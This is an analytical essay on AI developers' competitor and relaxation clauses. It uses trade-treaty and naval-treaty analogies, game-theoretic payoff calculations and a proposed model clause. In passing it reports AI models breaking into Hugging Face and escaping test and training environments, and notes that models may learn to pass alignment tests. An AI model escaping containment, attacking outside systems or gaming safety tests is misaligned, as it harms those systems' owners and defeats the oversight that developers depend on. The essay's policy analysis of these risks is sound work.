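The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that escape clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and to keep, provided that using them carries a penalty. When governments sign, they don't know which industries will later demand protection. Without an escape clause, a government under enough pressure will break the agreement, and the others will retaliate. If the clause carries no penalty, every government will use it whenever that is convenient. A moderate penalty limits its use to periods of unusual pressure, and a government that accepts the penalty shows the others that it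 wants to remain in the agreement.

The earlier payoff table can illustrate the argument. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance per round of an emergency, such as a shortage of cash, in which relaxing its safeguards is worth 4 more than usual. Both play grim trigger. A developer that relaxes in an emergency gains 6 at once, but afterwards averages 2.4 a round instead of 4. A strict agreement therefore survives emergencies only if 1.6δ/(1 − δ) is at least 6, which requires a discount factor, δ, of at least about 0.79.

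Now suppose the agreement lets a developer relax its safeguards for one round if it pays its rival 3. Relaxing gains it 2 in an ordinary round and 6 in an emergency, so it uses the clause only in emergencies and then returns to restraint. The payments cancel out over time, and each developer averages 4.2 a round. Breaking the agreement in an emergency would only save it the payment of 3. That isn't worthwhile if 1.8δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, so the agreement now survives if δ is at least about 0.63.

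The penalty for using the clause has to be above 2, or developers would use the clause in ordinary rounds, and below 6, or they would not use it even in an emergency. If δ is 0.7, the penalty also can't exceed 4.2, because above that a developer would rather break the agreement than accept it.

These calculations do not include effects on the public. With the clause, at least one developer relaxes in 19% of rounds. An agreement strict enough to hold without a clause would be safer, so the clause helps the public only if the developers are too impatient to keep a strict agreement.

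Rosendorff and Milner's argument concerns a party that is itself under pressure to escape, whereas a relaxation clause responds to another party's conduct. Charging a developer for retaliation would be a mistake, because following a rival that has relaxed is worth only 2 more than holding out, so a price of 3 would make the threat to match no longer credible. A price makes more sense when the developer is responding to an outsider or to its own commercial trouble. Similarly, a WTO member pays for using a safeguard but not for retaliation that the organisation has authorised.

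The economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger published a related theory of "managed trade" in 1990. When trade volumes surge, a government gains more from suddenly raising tariffs, while the value of future cooperation may not have changed. A trade agreement can survive if it allows somewhat more protection in such periods, so that a government would gain no more by cheating than it would lose in future cooperation.

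As before, a prize of 4 breaks restraint at a δ of ⅔, because the gain from relaxing first rises to 6 while future restraint is worth only 4. If both developers were allowed to drop a third of their safeguards for that round, and the gain from dropping the rest shrank in proportion, that gain would fall to 4 and the agreement would survive. Such a clause is sensible for tariffs, but for AI it would loosen safeguards when the race was most intense, which might also be when the models were most dangerous.

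### Relief or collapse

The table compares the features that could keep a departure from an agreement temporary and limited.

| Feature | 1936 naval treaty, Article 25 | INF Treaty | WTO safeguards | OpenAI's relaxation clause | Anthropic's duties to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Three months | Six months | Notice and consultation | Public acknowledgement, no set period | No duty to announce |
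| **Proof** | Statement of reasons | Statement of events | Published investigation | "Rigorously confirm" | Clear or strong evidence needed for the duty to apply |
| **Proportion** | As far as the party thinks necessary | None, since the party leaves | As far as necessary | One capability area, and above the rival's level | No limit if the duty doesn't apply |
| **Price** | Other parties become free too | Other party becomes free too | Compensation or retaliation | None | None |
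| **Expiry** | None before the treaty ends | None | Usually four years, eight at most | None | No date, but the duty can return |
| **Judge** | None | None | WTO panels | None outside the company | Usually none outside the company |

The naval and INF treaties both required notice, so a notice requirement does not distinguish clauses that provide relief from those that lead to a treaty's collapse. Notice did give the parties time to negotiate in 1938 and 1993. OpenAI may acknowledge a change only after deciding to make it, which would leave a rival no time to correct a mistake or improve its own safeguards.

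On paper, OpenAI's standard of proof is stricter than that of the naval powers, who acted on reports they could not confirm. Its limits on how far it may relax its requirements are also tighter in some ways than those in Article 25, which let a party build as large a ship as it thought necessary. But unlike a country using a trade safeguard, OpenAI does not have to show that it needs to relax them as far as it does.

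Only the trade rules combine a price for using the escape clause, an expiry date and an outside judge, and they are the only case here in which a party that used such a clause returned to its original obligations. One steel dispute can't prove that those features were the reason, especially since the United States and Europe had a large and continuing trade to protect, while the naval powers were preparing for war. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's conditional duties have all three features. An expiry date is the easiest to add, because a company can set one without anyone else's cooperation.

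### How companies differ from states

Every party to a treaty has accepted the same text. When the naval powers consulted in 1938, Britain and France had a recognised right to argue with the United States about its plans, whereas OpenAI's policy gives Google no such right. A company's clause creates no forum in which rivals could agree on an intermediate level, and if they tried to create one, they would face the antitrust problem.

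States also bind themselves more firmly than companies do. The US Senate had to approve the naval treaty, and leaving the later nuclear treaties required months of formal notice. A company can simply rewrite its safety policy, so exit clauses matter less to it.

Battleships were slow to build and hard to hide completely. The Yamato took 49 months from the laying of its keel to entering service, so a three-month wait was only 6% of that time. For AI developers competing over six-month periods, the same wait would reach the limit on the response lag, so they would have to consult within weeks. A treaty partner could also scrap a surplus ship before anyone used it, whereas a model can cause harm as soon as it is available.

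Companies have one advantage over states, because a government can require companies in its territory to disclose their safeguards and can punish them if they lie. No authority above Britain and Japan could require Japan to disclose its battleships. A government could also act as the judge that naval treaties never had, at least for developers within its reach.

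## What developers have done when rivals shipped or slowed down

When Britain used the escalator clause in 1936, it told its treaty partners which article it was invoking, how much tonnage it wanted to keep and why. AI developers rarely leave such a clear record. A company that weakens its safeguards because of a rival can invoke a clause, rewrite its policy so that it no longer needs one, or do less than it promised without telling anyone.

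A relaxation clause is tested directly only when a company invokes it. Rewriting the clause is also public, but it changes the rules for every later case, and the company may have several reasons for doing it. If a company quietly does less on safety, outsiders usually find out late or not at all.

### Has anyone invoked a relaxation clause?

OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its competitor clause, so there should be a public record if it uses the clause. It did not use the clause in its best-known decisions of 2026. In August it tightened its safeguards, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the abilities of its own model, Astra. It may still have acknowledged a smaller adjustment less prominently, such as in a system card.

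Even if OpenAI had never invoked its clause, that would be weak evidence. If it had a 30% chance of invoking the clause on each occasion that allowed it, there would be a 34% chance that it never did so on three such occasions. OpenAI could also have taken rivals' models into account in its ordinary test of safeguards, which requires no announcement.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November could plausibly have triggered a relaxation clause, at least for cybersecurity. By the end of that month Anthropic was holding back its own new models until it had better filters, whereas under the ratchet hypothesis it would have loosened its safeguards. But Anthropic has no relaxation clause, and it attributed the delay to the quality of its filters.

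### Signs of downward pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its latest models from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation could explain much of the cut, since software can run in an afternoon tests that used to take people weeks, but it explains less where experts need time to look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet.

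Safety documents also came late or not at all. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it regarded as an experimental release, about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Either company may have been hurrying to keep up with the other, or may have believed that its promise didn't cover the release.

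All three cases came before OpenAI published its relaxation clause on 15 April 2025, so the clause can't have caused them. If competition caused them, it lowered standards without such a clause, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, later listed the rewrite among the company's failings, along with a separate compliance framework that he considered weaker and lacking binding rules for models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply, which defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A company might want flexibility to keep pace with its rivals or to replace badly written rules.

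In the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They are well placed to know, but they were also asking the US government for help, which gave them a reason to stress what companies can't do alone.

### Signs of upward matching

Safety frameworks spread quickly. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also encouraging companies to adopt frameworks. Later that May, 16 companies made the Seoul commitment, and legal requirements came afterwards. Imitation explains the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks better than it explains those published after Seoul.

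Safeguards against biological misuse followed a similar pattern. Anthropic turned on its stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology eight weeks later. Both companies acted as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's example may have made that choice easier for OpenAI. The lack of firm evidence weakens the alternative explanation that their models reached similar abilities at about the same time and each company's own policy required it to act.

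The best example of a developer matching a rival's stronger safety commitment is access for outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. OpenAI announced a more limited programme in November. Between the two announcements, both companies signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators, and OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of its models' break-ins, so it had reasons besides Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators in.

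Most of this happened before Anthropic adopted its upward-matching clause, so something else must have spread the practices. Amodei credits recruitment. In his November essay, he writes that he asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

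This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, but the evidence for it comes from the chief executive whose strategy it supports. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other company about what recruits value.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's example matters most if the company is at the frontier, but staying there makes its rivals race harder. Amodei acknowledges this tension. He also accepts that a company can raise standards somewhat without leading, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to keep up whatever the consequences.

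### Anthropic's threshold finding

Anthropic's duties to delay apply only when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model. In November 2026 it came close to saying that it had reached that point.

Before its shares began trading, Anthropic filed a prospectus for investors on 26 October and amended it twice. In the first amendment it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November it reported "a determination that we have met this threshold" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The finding may have appeared first in the investor filings because American companies must tell investors about material risks.

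Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. One day earlier, it had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

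Relying on forecasts makes sense because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But forecasts are harder to check than the past data METR examined, and Anthropic has redacted some of the forecasts. According to Zinner, Anthropic also has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

The finding plausibly satisfies the part of Anthropic's competitor scenarios that concerns its own models. If so, what the company must do next depends on its rivals.

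A developer's duty to delay when it leads its rivals probably doesn't apply, because clear evidence of a lead will be hard to get. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's duty to delay when all its close competitors are careful probably doesn't apply either. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that over the summer, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself escaped from test environments. After that, few of these companies could convincingly argue that they had contained the risk.

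Anthropic therefore probably falls between the two scenarios and has no duty to delay. This is an inference from the policy. In its filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. It might also believe it has a clear lead but not have announced it.

Its other plans for this stage do not depend on rivals. They include keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by its own employees or AI systems. Its upward-matching clause still applies.

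### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both companies held back some of their work during the year. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). ABC News covered the company's fuller account later that month in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

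OpenAI paused again in September, this time both training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic announced most of its own restraint on 30 November.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
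|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Model training | Not stated | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra | Not stated | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Not stated | An agent's escape |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Time for security and alignment work |
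| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below the standard it wants |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a speed limit |

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Its pause in releases is separate and has no end date. The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Some reports conflated these measures.

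Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that as part of these steps Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious setback against rivals.

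Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the six-week delay to slow AI progress very little. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, but only if the company keeps to it for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent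 confirmation. In their analysis, the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic will try. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

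These estimates measure only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk without slowing progress. Nobody outside the company can judge yet whether it will.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, after OpenAI's pause that month and before Anthropic's delay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

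President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but for now a signatory that breaks its promise risks little beyond embarrassment. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

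Like the pact in Han and colleagues' model, the accord lets developers see who has joined, but it gives them no way to punish those that break it. No Chinese developer signed it, so a company could still blame an outside rival for its decision to lower its own safeguards.

If the developers are in a stag hunt, six signatures on the same document could still give them some of the confidence they need in one another. But the companies promised controls and audits, and a company can submit to an audit without slowing down.

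### Did restraint depend on rivals?

OpenAI cited its own models' break-ins and abilities as reasons for its restraint. Amodei called Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its own progress on safety by January. Neither company presented its restraint as a response to a rival's. By these accounts, both held back without a clause that required it, which is more restraint than you would expect from a strict reading of their policies.

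Rivals seem to have influenced how much restraint Anthropic was willing to accept. In September Amodei promised to admit evaluators whatever other companies did, but wrote that limits on the pace of AI development needed coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later it did slow down on its own, but only a little. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

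Anthropic may also have meant its delay to draw in other companies. CyberScoop reads it as an attempt to nudge them towards calling for a larger halt. If a period in the matching game lasts six months, six weeks is a response lag of 0.23 periods. With that game's payoffs, a developer gains by holding back for six weeks and resuming if nobody joins in, provided it thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to match. A short delay therefore lets a developer test whether its rival will match, at little loss and without publishing a clause.

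If Anthropic was reciprocating OpenAI's September pause, it was slow to do so. It released Mythos 5.2 about two months after the pause and announced its own delay three weeks after the release. It may have planned the release long before the pause, so the timing doesn't show that it was exploiting OpenAI's caution. A simpler explanation is that both companies held back in response to the same events. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

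Two companies and less than a year of pauses are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart. The record is also lopsided, because companies announce their own pauses, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's shorter tests from a newspaper's unnamed sources. An account based on announcements will therefore make developers look more careful than they are.

What Anthropic does in January should provide better evidence of whether its restraint depends on its rivals' restraint. Extending its delay while they train at full speed would show that it does not, while resuming training and citing their progress as the reason would show that it does. But if Anthropic resumes because it is satisfied with its safeguards, outsiders will still not know what it would have done under more pressure.

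## How to draft a clause that reciprocates without lowering the standard

OpenAI can change what it promises about rivals in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic can do so in its planned framework on the pace of AI development. A good clause would deter a careful rival from relaxing its standards first, without letting the developer lower its own standards to match a careless rival's. These aims conflict, so nearly every improvement has a drawback.

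| Design choice | Failure it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute floor | Careful developers follow a careless one down | A weaker threat, and a promise that may be too expensive to keep |
| A defined list of rivals and harms | Outsiders set off the clause, or a developer stretches its terms | The list dates, and rivals can work around it |
| An outside body that certifies the trigger | False alarms and convenient findings | Delay, and real breaches that nobody can prove |
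| Notice before relaxing | Mistakes that the accused rival could have corrected | Delay |
| A response limited to the affected safeguard | A weakness in one area spreads to others | The rival may not mind the response |
| Automatic expiry | Safeguards never come back | Repeated reviews |
| A duty to match upwards | Standards move only downwards | The expense of copying rivals |
| A price for invoking the clause | Casual use | Weaker deterrence if the price also applies to retaliation |

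### Repairing the ratchet example

In the ratchet example, A and B start with scores of 90 and 80 and may drop to 5 points above their lowest-scoring rival. The table tracks them as C releases at 40 and as the newcomer arrives at 20 and then leaves. The last column adds an event in which C raises its score to 85.

| Rule | A and B after C's release | After the newcomer leaves | After C rises to 85 |
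|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 45, 45 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Floor of 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Median rival instead of lowest | 50, 50 | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |
| Rule also works upwards | 45, 45 | 45, 45 | 90, 90 |
| Expiry, with a return to original levels | 45, 45 | 45, 45 | 90, 80 |
| Floor of 60 and expiry | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 90, 80 |

While C stays careless, the floor helps most. Using the median rival barely helps, because the median of two rivals is their average. The median would work better in a larger industry. With a third careful developer at 80, the median of A's rivals would be 80, so A could drop only to 85, and the other two careful developers could not drop at all.

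A list of rivals would also protect A and B. If their clauses named only each other, A could drop to 85 and nothing C or the newcomer did would matter. The list would need regular updates. It would also have to cover subsidiaries, because a listed company could otherwise release its riskiest model through one.

The clause should define harms as well. "High-risk" is vague, but OpenAI has described what made Astra Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every stage. An evaluator could test a rival's model against that description.

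### What a floor does to the threat

A floor protects the public from C but weakens the threats A and B pose to each other. If a full response is a drop to 45, A would fall 45 points and B 35. A floor of 60 limits A to 30 points, or two thirds of a full response, and B to 20, or 57%. We assume the rival's loss shrinks in proportion to the response. At a response lag of 0.25, a response must be more than two thirds of full strength to outweigh what a rival gains by relaxing first, so A's threat is borderline and B's is too weak. At a lag of 0.1, 56% is enough and both threats work. A developer that adopts a high floor therefore has to respond faster.

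A very high floor may not be believable either. Suppose A has a 90% chance of keeping a floor of 60 under pressure but only a 30% chance of keeping a floor of 80, and would fall to 45 if it abandoned either. Its expected score under pressure is 58.5 with the lower floor and 55.5 with the higher one. Rivals that expect A to abandon its floor also have less reason to keep their own safeguards. The best floor is probably one that the developer could keep even if it fell behind.

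Limiting the response to the affected safeguard also weakens the threat. If a rival that mainly sells coding tools drops its filters against biological weapons, it may not care whether OpenAI does the same. Loosening OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards would hurt that rival more, but it would punish the rival by exposing the public to a second danger. The narrower response is therefore better, even if it deters less.

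### Getting back to the original level

Once C rises to 85, a rule that also works upwards requires A and B to stay 5 points above their lowest rival. Each is the other's lowest rival, so they climb from 45 in steps of 5. B is back at 80 after seven rounds, or 21 months if a round lasts three months. Both reach 90 after nine rounds, which leaves B more careful than it was at the start. With a floor of 60, B needs only four rounds to return to 80.

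Automatic expiry restores the original standards faster. If A's and B's permission to relax lapses every three months unless the trigger still applies, they return to 90 and 80 within three months of C's improvement. Expiry doesn't restore those standards while C stays at 40, because A and B can keep renewing their permission. A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so the clause should never permit that release.

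A duty to match upwards can raise the standard, whereas expiry can only restore the old one. But a rival could adopt a safeguard that is cheap for itself and expensive for others to match. Anthropic avoids this by promising to match only safeguards that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. Publishing safety techniques would bring more of them within that limit. Amodei counts other companies' adoption of published techniques as part of what he calls a "Race to the Top".

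### Proof takes time

A response lag below a third of the period makes restraint the better choice even for a developer that doesn't know what its rival will do. In a six-month period, that leaves 61 days to spot a breach, confirm it and give notice. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them. A certifier working at that speed would use half of the 61 days, or nearly all of the time available if developers began releasing major models every three months.

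Certification prevents most false alarms but also misses some real relaxations. In the earlier example, a developer noticed 80% of real relaxations and had a 2% false-alarm rate, and only 45% of its alarms were genuine. If an outside body with the same error rates checks each alarm independently, 97% of the alarms it confirms are genuine. But the two together confirm only 64% of real relaxations, slightly below the two-thirds chance of a response needed to deter a rival when the lag is 0.25.

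Giving the outside body better access would solve this. If it recognised 95% of the real relaxations the developer referred to it, the two together would confirm 76% of all real relaxations. That would be enough even if the check raised the lag to 0.3, where the required chance is 71%.

METR's terms at Anthropic are a useful model for such a body. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Under similar terms, a rival would at least know how much of the case it had to take on trust.

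Cotra worries that talk of verification and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. This is a strong objection to certifying that a rival has contained all catastrophic risk, as Anthropic's duties to delay would require, but a much weaker one to certifying misuse filters, because testers can try to get past them. A relaxation clause could therefore cover only misuse, where the marginal-risk argument is also strongest.

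Another objection is that evaluators have no power. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei for comparing METR's role at Anthropic to that of bank regulators, who matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. A certifier under a relaxation clause would have a little more power than METR has now, since its finding would free other developers to respond, but it could not make the careless developer change anything.

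Notice before a response gives the accused rival a chance to correct a mistake or repair its safeguards. That notice would be worth little if the developer could rewrite the clause without warning. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The clause therefore needs to require the same notice for changes that weaken it as for responses.

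### What the clause should cost to use

A penalty should apply only when a developer relaxes its safeguards in response to an outsider, because penalizing retaliation against another participant would weaken the threat of retaliation. In the earlier case, C, an outsider, takes 1 from each developer that keeps its safeguards. A and B then get 3 each if both keep theirs, but A would get 6 by relaxing while B did not. The penalty must exceed 3 to stop A from citing C just to get ahead of B.

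Paying B would invite antitrust questions, and B might come to welcome A's lapses. A fund that helps hospitals and other defenders install security fixes would be a better recipient. A could deposit the money in advance, so that it could not relax its standard first and then refuse to pay.

### Responding without loosening anything

A developer can also punish a careless rival while keeping its own safeguards. It can publish the finding, stop sharing research with the rival, or ask the government to act. If these steps together lowered the rival's payoff by 2.5 over a full period, and they took effect a tenth of the way through, the rival would lose 2.25, slightly more than the 2 it gained by relaxing its safeguards first.

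These steps keep the public safer than a second unguarded model would, but they leave the responding developer worse off, because it keeps losing customers to its careless competitor. A developer could therefore start with these steps and loosen a safeguard only if they failed.

Each step has limits. Publicity may not trouble a company whose customers want fewer restrictions, and a government may have no power over a foreign company. Developers that agree to shut out a rival could face an antitrust case for a boycott. They should keep sharing warnings about attacks with the rival, because withholding them would hurt its users.

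None of this helps if every developer has already relaxed its standard. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood published a method for the equivalent problem in the Cold War, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a series of small concessions and carries them out on schedule, even if the other side doesn't respond at first. It invites the other side to reciprocate in any way, takes larger steps if the other side does, and keeps enough strength to retaliate if the other side exploits a concession.

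In the best-known example, President Kennedy said in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline ten days later and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August. Negotiators were already working on both agreements, so the speech was at most part of the cause.

Unlike tit-for-tat, GRIT tolerates some unanswered concessions, and keeping them small limits the loss. In the payoff table, a developer that keeps all its safeguards while its rival relaxes gives up 2 a round. If payoffs scale with the size of the concession, one a tenth as large means giving up 0.2 a round, or 1 over five unanswered rounds.

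OpenAI and Anthropic recently had an exchange of this kind, though over information rather than safeguards. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's record, "responding in kind". No clause required either company to do this. However, a company gives up less by disclosing information than by pausing, so the exchange is only weak evidence that they would match each other's pauses.

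A concession also persuades rivals only if they believe the developer gave up something valuable to make it. Karpf points out that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation despite his concern about the race. A delay would have been harder to dismiss as public relations.

### The proposals for common rules

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed rules for the whole industry. Such rules would tie a developer's safeguards to a shared standard instead of its rivals' conduct.

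OpenAI proposes two principles. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

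Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers not cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Companies would first have to measure perplexity in the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens, the fragments that a model predicts one at a time, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.56 and appears far past the limit. Measuring loss per character on an agreed text would fix this, but not the drawbacks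 Kaplan identified.

The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin reports that OpenAI's post specifies no first limit, no body to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair about the text so far, but too harsh on the idea of a limit that moves as safety methods improve. Developers also have no agreed way to show that their safeguards are sufficient. In September, OpenAI called rigorous safety cases "an aspirational north star".

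Amodei instead wants a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists his five principles, most of which would fix a weakness in existing clauses.

| Principle | Weakness it would repair |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments for each new frontier model at the start of training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Rivals can't see unreleased systems |
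| Mandatory testing by government or licensed bodies, with power to block a model | No floor binds the careless developer |
| Evaluators with roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | Certifiers reach only companies that let them in |
| A speed limit on using new models to improve later ones | A lead in automated research is a large prize |
| Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Whoever slows alone falls behind |

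The power to block models matters most because it would apply even to a company like C, which other developers' clauses don't deter. Amodei argues that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, even if every other company is careful, which is also the main point of the ratchet example.

Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block models, but expects unavoidable disputes over which risks are unacceptable. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety. He also thinks American rules alone can't make the risk very small, because that would take many years of slower progress and the US lead over China is much shorter. On that view, the law would need an international agreement alongside it.

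Leicht's more basic complaint, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), is that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice. He thinks policymakers will later turn to a flawed version unless people work out definitions and enforcement now. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's, which at least specifies a waiting period and a government power.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. So companies will probably need their own clauses for some time.

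### What would make a clause unnecessary

A law that bound every relevant developer would largely keep these clauses from lowering the standard. If it set a minimum of 70 in the ratchet example, C would have to rise from 40 to 70, and A and B could drop only to 75. Even with A and B using their clauses in full, the average of the three would be about 73, compared with 70 before anyone relaxed. If the minimum were 80 or more, B could not use its clause to relax at all.

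Such a law would have to leave room for higher standards. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

Liability could make a relaxation clause useless to the company that wrote it. In the earlier example, a month of exposure did harm worth 10 and safeguards cost 2 a month. If a developer expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm, it would keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did. But liability can't have that effect for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

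Common rules could also make safeguards less burdensome. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would require very strong protection against model theft, but a company would not have to guard against theft by developers under a credible safety regime. That would reward companies for joining, which existing clauses do only weakly.

### A model clause

The following replacement for OpenAI's sentence is the author's illustration. No company has proposed it.

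> 1. If another frontier developer releases a system that meets our threshold for serious misuse but lacks comparable safeguards, we will refer the case to a named outside body. The body has 30 days to decide whether the system meets the threshold and whether expert testers can defeat its safeguards in less than half the time they need to defeat ours.
> 2. If the body confirms both, we will publish the finding and ask the government to act.
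> 3. If the developer is on our published list of rivals and has not repaired its safeguards within 14 days, we may loosen the corresponding safeguard. We will allow each developer this grace period once a year.
> 4. If the developer is not on the list, we may loosen only a safeguard that the outside body finds no longer prevents serious harm, and only after paying a fixed sum into a fund for defenders.
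> 5. We will never go below our published floor or release model weights under this clause. Every change ends after 90 days unless the outside body confirms the grounds again.
> 6. We will match a listed rival's better safeguard within 90 days if we can do so at similar cost.
> 7. We will give 90 days' notice before weakening this clause.

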